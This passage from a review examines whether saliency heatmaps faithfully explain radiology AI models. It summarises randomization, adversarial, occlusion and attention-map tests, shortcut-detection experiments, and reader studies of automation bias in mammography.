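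Passing the randomization test therefore rules out a map that only detects edges, but not one that depends on the weights and still misrepresents what the network used, such as the Grad-CAM maps that coloured a strip of the image the network could not use. Some researchers conclude more from a pass. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports that Grad-CAM maps changed under randomization in three networks and infers that the maps give reliable insight into the features behind a diagnosis.

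### Eight methods on two sets of chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomization test to radiology and added three criteria. They used 10,675 radiographs from a pneumothorax collection annotated with outlines and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection annotated with boxes, and held back about a tenth of each for testing. Most of the maps came from an Inception-v3 network trained only to predict whether the disease was present.

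The first criterion was localization, which the team measured by treating every pixel as a separate prediction and calculating the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the radiologists' outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1, while a random map's score is about equal to the share of the image inside the outline, which may be only a few per cent for a small pneumothorax.

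For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained on outlines. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained on boxes. The team also averaged all the outlines or boxes from the other radiographs into one fixed mask, which tests the same thing as Qiu's moved boxes. It scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, did significantly better than the mask.

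Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation located pneumonia about as well with random network weights as with trained ones. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, located it better with random weights. What these maps showed about the location of pneumonia therefore can't have come from the network's training.

For the remaining criteria, Arun and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. It is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no structural similarity. A method passed the randomization test if its maps from the trained and the random network were less alike than maps of two different patients typically are. To test repeatability, they compared maps from two Inception-v3 networks trained separately on the same data. To test reproducibility, they compared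 maps from Inception-v3 with maps from DenseNet-121. In the table, a method is repeatable or reproducible if the SSIM was above 0.5. Each cell gives the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

| Method | Better placed than the fixed mask | Changed with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
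| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

Five saliency methods failed the randomization test on pneumothorax and two failed it on pneumonia. None met all four criteria on either collection. The networks trained on locations were more consistent than the saliency methods. The outputs of two such networks, trained separately on pneumothorax, had a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.976, compared with 0.643 for XRAI, the most repeatable saliency method, and 0.176 for SmoothGrad, the least repeatable. Part of that gap may arise because predicted outlines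 leave most of the image blank, which makes them more alike.

XRAI had the best placement and the most consistent maps, but it failed the randomization test on both diseases. Its maps may depend mainly on the image, which would explain both the consistency and the failure. Such a map stays the same whichever network it is supposed to describe, and even an edge detector would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Inconsistency is also hard to interpret, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps should then differ. Inconsistency still matters to a radiologist, because the heatmap for the same radiograph may change after a vendor retrains its model, even if the score doesn't.

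A poorly placed map can still be faithful to the model. Arun and colleagues point out that a network may rely on a chest tube that lies mostly outside the outline.

### Verdicts that depend on the details of the test

Several methods in the table passed or failed by very little. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed because its maps from the trained and random networks had an average SSIM of 0.430, below the limit of 0.435. Plain gradients failed with 0.250 against a limit of 0.239. XRAI failed by much more, with 0.814 against 0.631. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed by 0.004, and only after the team had randomized the last block of layers.

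The same kind of test has given different results on other radiographs. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024), Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the four criteria to radiographs of the arm and hand. Five of six methods passed the randomization test, including integrated gradients and XRAI. In an earlier conference abstract on this work, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), only three had passed, and Grad-CAM was not among them. Four of the six pass-or-fail results changed between the two versions. In both versions, no method met all four criteria.

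In the 2024 version, the radiologists' boxes had an average intersection over union of 0.613 with one another, and the most repeatable saliency method reached 0.551 between two trained networks. The maps' inconsistency looks less dramatic beside this human benchmark than beside a score of 0.976.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes the randomization test's unstable results to differences in the images and the task. Its experiments put several objects into one picture, so a network trained to recognise one of them had to ignore the others. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method's result on photographs is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on chest radiographs, and a vendor would have to test its own network.

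### Changing the image so that the score and the map separate

Randomization tests a saliency method on a network that would not be used in practice. In 2024, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, kept the networks intact and changed the radiographs instead. They asked whether a map changes when the prediction changes (sensitivity) and whether it stays the same when the prediction stays the same (robustness). They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-152 to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion, and tested seven saliency methods on 202 radiographs.

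For the sensitivity test, a computer search made tiny changes to each radiograph that reversed the network's prediction but kept the map close to the original. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the network and the method. At 0.01, the network gave nearly every patient with the finding a lower score than nearly every patient without it. The average SSIM between the new and original maps was at least 0.76. On one radiograph, the probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1% to 2%, while the highlighted regions changed little.

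In the robustness test, the search shifted the heatmap's colour towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the predictions unchanged. The AUROC stayed at 0.88. The new Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of only 0.32 with the originals and 0.65 with the square. Maps from the other methods were easier to manipulate and reached an SSIM of at least 0.74 with the square.

Zhang and colleagues summarise both tests with the same measure, the prediction-saliency correlation. For each image they measure how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed, then correlate the two amounts across images. The correlation would be close to 1 if the maps changed most for the images whose predictions changed most, and they consider a value above 0.5 a high correlation. They report a maximum of 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness, though individual entries in their tables reach 0.26 and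 0.13.

After practising on 150 labelled pairs of radiographs, two physicians with experience in chest imaging tried to pick out the altered radiograph in 270 pairs. A radiologist with 15 years of experience was right 121 times, and the other physician 63 times. The researchers take the radiologist's better result as a sign that experience helps, but even that result is no better than guessing, which would give about 135 correct answers.

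The team also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its design. They made the altered images with their own networks and passed them to the prototype, which produced its own maps. Its average AUROC over four findings dropped by 8.6%, while the maps kept an SSIM above 0.88. This is the closest any of these tests comes to a product. But a drop of that size means that most patients kept roughly their place in the ranking, so most maps would not be expected to change much. The four published examples do show large changes in probability with nearly the same map, but an average over all images can't show how common such cases were.

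### Does the worst case matter?

An obvious objection is that the researchers searched for these changes, and a search for images on which the map and the score disagree will tend to find some. No scanner or patient would produce such changes by accident. The prediction-saliency correlation has the same weakness because it comes from images that the researchers had altered to keep either the map or the prediction fixed. A low value was therefore likely from the start, and it doesn't estimate how closely maps follow predictions across ordinary patients.

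The objection is right about frequency, because Zhang and colleagues define robustness in terms of random changes to the image but test it with optimised ones, and they leave realistic variation between patients and imaging settings to future work. Their results do refute the stronger claim that a familiar-looking map guarantees a sound score. Using several saliency methods at once wouldn't provide that guarantee either, because the team found that the methods could agree with one another and all be inconsistent with the prediction. The altered images also affected the prototype, so their harm was not limited to the networks used to make them.

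Some of the unchanged maps may not have been wrong. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, and a network may find weaker evidence in the same place. The toy network also produced the same overlay with very different probabilities. The sensitivity test shows an extreme case of this limit. The robustness test points to a more serious fault, because the colour moved to a corner that shouldn't matter while the network performed as well as before.

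### Covering parts of the radiograph

Occlusion tests the heatmap on ordinary images. Qiu divided each radiograph into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, covered one patch at a time with the image's average grey, and recorded how the score for the finding changed. The 256 changes form a second map, which shows how much the score depends on each patch. He then ranked the patches by each map and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the patches are in the same order in both rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

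On ChestX-ray14, the average correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.20 when the model was a DenseNet-121, 0.18 for a ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.14 for a ResNet-50. Plain class activation maps did slightly better, at 0.22, 0.19 and 0.16. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM again averaged 0.20, and the correlation was positive for 86% of the boxes. The colour therefore tends to lie where covering the image changes the model's output, but the relationship is weak.

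The true agreement may be somewhat better than these figures. The heatmaps had only 7 by 7 cells, so many neighbouring patches had nearly the same colour and their order was arbitrary. Covering one small patch probably changes the score very little in most places, which adds noise to the ranking. Occlusion also has weaknesses as a reference; for example, a grey patch looks unnatural. Qiu also tried removing parts of the image in the order given by each map and measuring how the score fell. In that test, the ranking of the mapping methods varied from network to network.

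Grad-CAM and occlusion maps can agree more closely when the target is compact. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* reports a correlation of 0.537 between the two for a bright tumour on an MRI scan, but this is a single case.

### Attention maps of vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer, such as "cardiomegaly present". Many contain attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the image feeds into the next step of the computation. Developers can display these weights as a heatmap without a separate saliency method, but the heatmap may not show what the answer was based on.

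*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared such maps with occlusion maps on radiographs from the PadChest collection. The study tested versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, as well as the general-purpose Qwen3-VL and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD.

| Model and map | Images | Correlation with occlusion map | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three image classifiers, Grad-CAM | ChestX-ray14 | 0.14 to 0.20 | Qiu |
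| MedGemma versions, attention | PadChest | −0.17 to −0.05 | Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| MedGemma versions, attention | VinDr-CXR | 0.05 to 0.06 | Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| Qwen3-VL, attention | PadChest | −0.12 | Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| LLaVA-RAD, attention | PadChest | 0.14 | Sadanandan and Behzadan |

A negative value means that brighter patches tended to matter less to the answer. All the negative values are small, and for MedGemma the sign reversed on a second collection, so the safest reading is that attention was nearly unrelated to the parts of the image that affected the answer. Integrated gradients did no better. On PadChest, its correlation with the size of the occlusion effects was between −0.28 and −0.21 for three versions of MedGemma.

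LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not reassuring, because the model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text of the question. Covering parts of the radiograph could therefore hardly change its answers, so the correlation compares the attention map with very small effects. A radiologist who saw colour over the heart could not tell that the model would have given the same answer without the image.

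MedGemma also shows that a model can answer more consistently without producing more faithful maps. The researchers trained some versions to give the same answer when someone rephrased a question, and the version that changed its answers least had the most negative correlation.

As a check on their methods, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, and its maps matched radiologists' outlines clearly better than chance. They also revealed each image piece by piece, in order of brightness on the map, and averaged the model's score over the steps. For one classifier the average was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. The vision-language models differed from random by no more than 0.024, but the classifier's advantage was also only 0.024.

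A model's answer can depend on the right area even if no map shows it. CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest radiographs, doesn't expose the attention weights needed for such a map, so the researchers covered the radiologists' box and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box weakened the answer much more on VinDr-CXR, but on PadChest the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The study's vision-language models were fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results don't cover systems trained to draw a box for each statement.

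### From a faithful map to a radiologist's decision

None of these tests includes a radiologist deciding whether to accept a finding. The two physicians who worked with Zhang and colleagues looked only for altered images. Some tests leave out wrong findings. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses realistic edits to parts of a radiograph, which avoids unnatural grey patches, but evaluates maps only for questions the model answered correctly.

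A mark that fails as an explanation can still help a radiologist check a finding. In the version of Annalise CXR with separate networks for classification and outlining, randomizing the classifier would leave every outline unchanged. The outlines would therefore fail the 2018 randomization test, but they could still lead a radiologist to a nodule.

A map can pass these tests even when the network's finding is wrong. When a network mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, its map can change with the weights, match the occlusion results and still highlight a plausible place. Whether the radiologist then recognises the fold or reports a pneumothorax depends on how visible the difference is and how much the radiologist relies on the colour.

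Clinicians' opinions of a map can't establish whether it follows the model. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, although its maps had hardly changed when Adebayo's team randomized a network's weights.

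## Tests of whether a map exposes wrong findings and shortcuts

The best evidence that heatmaps can expose errors comes from researchers who used them to study a model's overall behavior. Unlike a radiologist with one patient's map, they could compare maps from many patients and run further tests when they suspected a problem.

### How researchers found shortcuts with heatmaps

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of three hospital systems a radiograph came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of new radiographs from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai in New York. The heatmaps suggested one reason, since on average they were strongest in the corners of the image, and on individual radiographs they highlighted the metal token that marks the patient's left or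 right side. Most regions of a radiograph were enough to identify the hospital, so the researchers had to subtract the map's average value to make the token stand out.

These maps came from the network that recognised hospitals, so they couldn't show whether a pneumonia detector relied on the same clue. Zech and colleagues tested this by training networks on groups of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. When pneumonia was equally common in both halves, the network had an AUROC of 0.739 on new patients from the two systems and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two systems but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to treat the hospital as evidence of pneumonia, which didn't help elsewhere.

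The researchers noticed another clue only when they looked through the radiographs. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Because pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, a pneumonia detector could exploit this difference. An inversion changes every pixel, so there is no particular area for a heatmap to highlight.

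DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, made more use of heatmaps. They trained networks to detect COVID-19, following the approach used for many published systems. The 408 positive radiographs came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. On radiographs from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

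The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted side markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges or the diaphragm. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The negative radiograph's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive one's fell to less than 1/250 of what they had been. The researchers also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only four of these swaps raised the negative radiograph's odds more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive one's as much. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative radiograph, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied its predicted odds by about 700.

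DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of image-generating networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also changed the markers and the image borders. The edited images show both where and how the two groups differ.

The heatmaps helped by suggesting which features to test. They may also give reason to suspect a shortcut that testing at another hospital would not reveal. The COVID-19 networks relied on how patients were positioned, and in both the training collection and the Spanish one, positioning differed in a similar way between positive and negative patients. A network that used this shortcut could therefore keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital, but its heatmap might still highlight the shoulders.

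*RoentMod* (2025), which describes a program for editing chest radiographs, notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts. They also have to recognise a shortcut when it appears on a map. For example, DeGrave's team found colour on the diaphragm suspicious because radiologists don't usually assess COVID-19 there.

Other methods can look for shortcuts that have no clear location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative images. The networks found that the two groups differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks named concepts by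 their importance to a model. When a model was asked to separate normal from abnormal radiographs, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A developer can learn more from a name like this than from heatmap colour over the heart, where a pacemaker wire and an enlarged heart can overlap.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Without a complete list of the shortcuts in these collections, nobody could count how many the heatmaps missed. Other teams therefore planted a shortcut in the training images and checked whether the heatmaps showed it.

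In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. They altered the same share of positive images in the training and test sets, up to 100%, by adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction along the bottom. A network that used the shortcut therefore did better on the test. When every positive image had the shortcut, the AUROC was almost 1, so a developer would have seen no sign of a problem in that figure.

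The team scored each map by the share of the shortcut's pixels that were among the map's 10% most strongly highlighted pixels. A random map would score about 0.1. To be sure that the network depended on the shortcut, they used only images for which adding the shortcut reversed the prediction.

SHAP did best of five methods applied to an ordinary network. It found the tags very well but the lines poorly, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its use of image patches, because one patch can cover a small tag completely. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the shortcut.

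Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and then calculates its prediction from that map, gave the most balanced results. A follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), found that the classifier's general map for an enlarged heart captured 74.7% of the tag's pixels. After the developers trained the classifier to avoid the tag's area, the figure was 0.2%. Maps can therefore reveal a visible shortcut, at least with a suitable method, but both tests measured colour on a tag whose position the researchers already knew.

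Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the person looking at the maps doesn't know about the shortcut. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs and added the tag "MGH" to the images of children who had not reached puberty. A network counted as relying on the tag if adding it to other children's images changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty", and as normal if it changed no more than 10%.

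The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between pairs of maps. The first two columns of numbers compare a network's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The last column compares the faulty network's map with the normal network's map when the image has no tag.

| Method | Tag present, network relies on it | Tag present, network doesn't rely on it | No tag, faulty and normal network compared |
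|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspected the tag could check an image containing one and see the tag highlighted. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network didn't rely on it, with scores only 0.09 to 0.21 lower. A highlighted hospital marker is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the marker, and a radiologist who rejects a finding because of the highlighting might be rejecting a correct one.

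If none of the images had a tag, the engineer would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. The faulty network's maps looked much like the normal network's with guided backpropagation, and fairly different with the other methods. That difference is of limited help, because an engineer would not usually have a normal network for comparison, and Arun's team had found that two networks trained on the same data can also produce quite different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods worked poorly even if the researchers knew what to look for.

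*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to measure how much explanations from models with and without a shortcut differ. It found that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. A program might therefore detect a faulty model from its maps even if a person would not.

Adebayo's team also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median with the maps was still 3 when the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Only the group that had the warning and saw scores for named concepts rejected the classifier, with a median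 of 2.

The maps made people less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier but didn't lead them to reject it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), all the birds in the training photographs had sky behind them and all the dogs had a bamboo forest. The maps clearly highlighted these backgrounds, but users again didn't convincingly reject the model. None of these participants was reading radiographs, and a radiologist may be quicker to see that a hospital tag is irrelevant. Still, the results show that a map can reveal a shortcut without making its viewer act on it.

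### A better map from a worse model

Developers who find a shortcut may retrain the model and check whether the new maps look better. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether models with better maps also perform better on new data.

In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on radiographs from the NIH and a Spanish hospital. In the training images, most patients with the condition came from one source and most without it came from the other. The test images had the opposite pattern. The AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the condition was equally common in both sources. Averaged over many images and ten training runs, the maps gave a hint of the problem, with more weight on the shoulder when the source predicted the disease. A developer with one network and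 no comparison would find this harder to notice.

In another experiment, the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. It predicted pneumonia in the training images, but the relation was reversed in the test images. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20, worse than guessing. Viviano and colleagues then trained networks to ignore the area outside radiologists' boxes. One technique trained the network to respond the same way to an image whether or not its background was scrambled. This raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the average IoU between the map and the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Another technique, which penalised large gradients outside the boxes, raised the IoU to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

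One likely reason is that a shortcut can also appear inside the box. The direction of the X-rays affects the whole picture, so a network can use it even when its map covers the right part of the lung. The training sets were small and the reversal between training and testing was extreme, so the link may be stronger in ordinary use. But a developer can't assume that a better-looking map means the shortcut is gone.

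### 303,768 decisions at three sites

Tests with planted shortcuts show whether maps expose a faulty model, but a radiologist needs to know whether a particular finding is wrong. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a test of this on real errors at new hospitals. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made one decision per possible finding on each radiograph. With 12 findings at the NIH and in Hanoi and eight at Stanford, this gave 303,768 decisions per model.

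The models flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the model and the site. The thresholds also worked differently at new sites. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still generally scored those patients higher than patients without oedema. A hospital that installed such a model could not rely on the error rates from the hospital where it was trained, so a warning about individual errors would be particularly useful.

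The heatmaps were often in the wrong place. On the 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' points were inside it 88.8% of the time. Saporta's team had found a similar gap. But badly placed maps could still help expose wrong findings if the maps for false positives were worse than those for correct findings.

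To test this, the researchers needed a measure that works without a radiologist's outline, because a false finding has none. They used anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total intensity, the enrichment is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1, and one concentrated outside the chest has less than 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because some hospitals frame the chest more tightly than others.

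If implausible maps were a sign of error, correct flags would tend to have higher enrichment than false ones. For DenseNet-121, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags had an enrichment below 1. A radiologist who relied on colour outside the chest to spot errors would have had few warnings, although at least about half of the flags were wrong.

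### Confidence as a rival to the map

A model's confidence is a simpler signal of error. Chapagai and colleagues measured it as the distance between the model's score and the threshold. The table shows how well confidence and enrichment separated correct flags from false ones. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen false one.

| Radiographs | DenseNet-121, confidence | DenseNet-121, enrichment | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, enrichment |
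|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

Confidence was better in all six comparisons, though only moderately good. Enrichment was close to guessing in every case except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

In the Hanoi example, DenseNet-121 raised 1,160 flags, of which 656, or 56.6%, were false. If a hospital kept half of the flags at random, about 328 of the 580 would be false. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced the false share to 50.3%, or about 292 flags. Keeping the half in which the model was most confident reduced it to 42.1%, or about 244.

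This was the most favourable site for heatmaps, but compared with a random choice, they still removed less than half as many false flags as confidence did. At the NIH, keeping the flags with the highest enrichment slightly raised the false share, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Selecting by confidence also loses correct flags. Keeping only the confident half in Hanoi would have discarded about 168 of the 504 correct flags.

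Enrichment might still improve error detection when combined with confidence, even if it is weaker alone. The researchers built an error detector from the model's confidence and the agreement between its predictions for a radiograph and for its mirror image. They fitted the detector on NIH patients, with and without enrichment, and compared the two versions on other patients. For flagged findings, enrichment never raised the AUROC by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, enrichment lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

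Using enrichment did harm in Hanoi because its relation to correctness was reversed there. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with chest-centred maps were more likely to be correct. When the team refitted the detector on local cases, enrichment received a positive weight, but the gain for flags was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance.

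LIME and SHAP maps for the same network shifted in the same direction as the Grad-CAM maps, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. The mix of findings probably explains part of it. In Hanoi, median enrichment was 1.94 for maps of an enlarged heart and 1.33 for maps of infiltration, a vague term for cloudy areas in the lung. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on 195 radiographs, but only 58 in the whole set showed it, so at least 137 flags were false. Low enrichment could therefore seem to predict errors simply because it was typical of a finding the model often got wrong. Within individual findings, using enrichment to predict errors was close to guessing at both the NIH and the Hanoi hospitals.

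The labels may also have contributed. Some of the flags counted as false at the NIH were probably real findings that the automatic labels had missed, while in Hanoi five radiologists agreed on the labels.

Enrichment did contain some information about missed findings. When a model failed to flag an abnormality, its weak evidence was often more concentrated in the chest than when there was nothing to find. At Stanford, using this information improved a detector refitted on local cases by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. But a hospital would need its own labelled cases to use it, and a radiologist usually sees no map when the software flags nothing.

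A shortcut can make a model more confident, as the side marker did when it multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a million. High confidence would then make the error look safe, whereas a heatmap might highlight the marker. Chapagai's results favour confidence for ranking the errors these two models made at three sites, but they don't show that confidence can detect shortcuts.

### Why a confident mistake has a plausible map

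Enrichment and confidence were nearly unrelated among flags, so the maps contained information that the confidence score lacked, but that information didn't indicate whether a flag was right.

In networks like DenseNet-121, a high score requires strong positive values somewhere in the class activation map. These values usually lie in the chest because the network has learned to respond to patterns that accompany chest disease. When normal tissue or a different abnormality resembles one of those patterns, it produces similar values in a similar place. The model then gives a wrong finding a high score, with a heatmap that looks much like the map of a correct one. The transformer's maps aren't tied to the score in this way, but enrichment was no better at exposing its errors with any of the three saliency methods.

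A map is more likely to expose an error when the cause of the error lies outside the anatomy, like a metal token in the corner of the image. This helps explain why heatmaps were useful to the teams studying shortcuts but helped so little with checking individual flags. Most of the false flags in the 2026 study had maps centred on the chest, whatever had caused the error.

The study's main limitation is that enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. It measures only whether the map lies in the chest, using a region large enough to contain nearly everything radiologists had marked. If the model reported a pneumothorax and the only suspicious line was on the left, a map over the right lung would still score well, though a radiologist would immediately see the mismatch. The study also used heatmaps from image-level classifiers, so it doesn't show how well boxes or outlines from a product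 trained to draw them would expose errors.

Radiologists can also inspect the tissue under the mark. They might recognise a supposed nodule as the end of a rib, or find the same shadow on a radiograph from five years earlier, and reject the flag even though its map was centred on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues had no readers in their study, so they could not measure how often a map would prompt such a check or make the false finding more convincing.

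## Experiments on readers given AI advice with and without a map

Computed measures differ little between maps for true and false findings, but a radiologist may notice something in the maps that those measures miss. To test this, an experimenter has to give readers the same AI advice, some of it wrong, with and without the map, and count how often they follow it. The experimenter also has to randomize the order of the conditions, because readers get to know the cases and how the software tends to behave as they go.

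Suppose an AI system correctly judges whether a disease is present on 80 of 100 radiographs. Readers without a map follow 75% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they give 60 + 12 = 72 correct answers. With map A, they follow 85% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and give 68 + 14 = 82 correct answers. With map B, they follow 85% of the right advice but also 50% of the wrong advice, and give 68 + 10 = 78 correct answers.

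Both maps improve overall accuracy, although readers with map B catch fewer of the AI's errors than readers with no map. If the AI were right about only 40 of the 100 radiographs, map B would lower the number of correct answers from 66 to 64. Researchers therefore have to report readers' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

Many reader studies compare marked AI output with no AI at all, so they can't separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the advice. Gleamer's and Qure.ai's clearance studies used this design, as did *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*.

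### Wrong advice without a map

Radiologists often follow wrong advice even when it comes without a heatmap. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

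According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Readers showed this automation bias without seeing a heatmap, which leaves a lot of room for one to improve their accuracy.

### Mammograms with altered recommendations

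The best result for heatmaps comes from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026) by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms under three conditions: alone, with an AI system's recommended category, and with the category plus a Grad-CAM heatmap. Without telling the readers, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but believable.

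In half of the readings with altered advice, the radiologists saw the recommendation before forming an opinion. They followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without a heatmap and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. In the other half, they read the mammogram first and then saw the recommendation. They wrongly revised their first reading in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%) without a heatmap and in 31 of 180 (17.2%) with one.

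Reading the mammogram first therefore gave little protection. The true rate of harmful revision may be higher than 33.9%, because a reader can only change a correct first reading to a wrong one, and some of the 180 were probably wrong already.

The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations without a heatmap and 20.0% with one. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without a heatmap and still followed about one in six when they had it.

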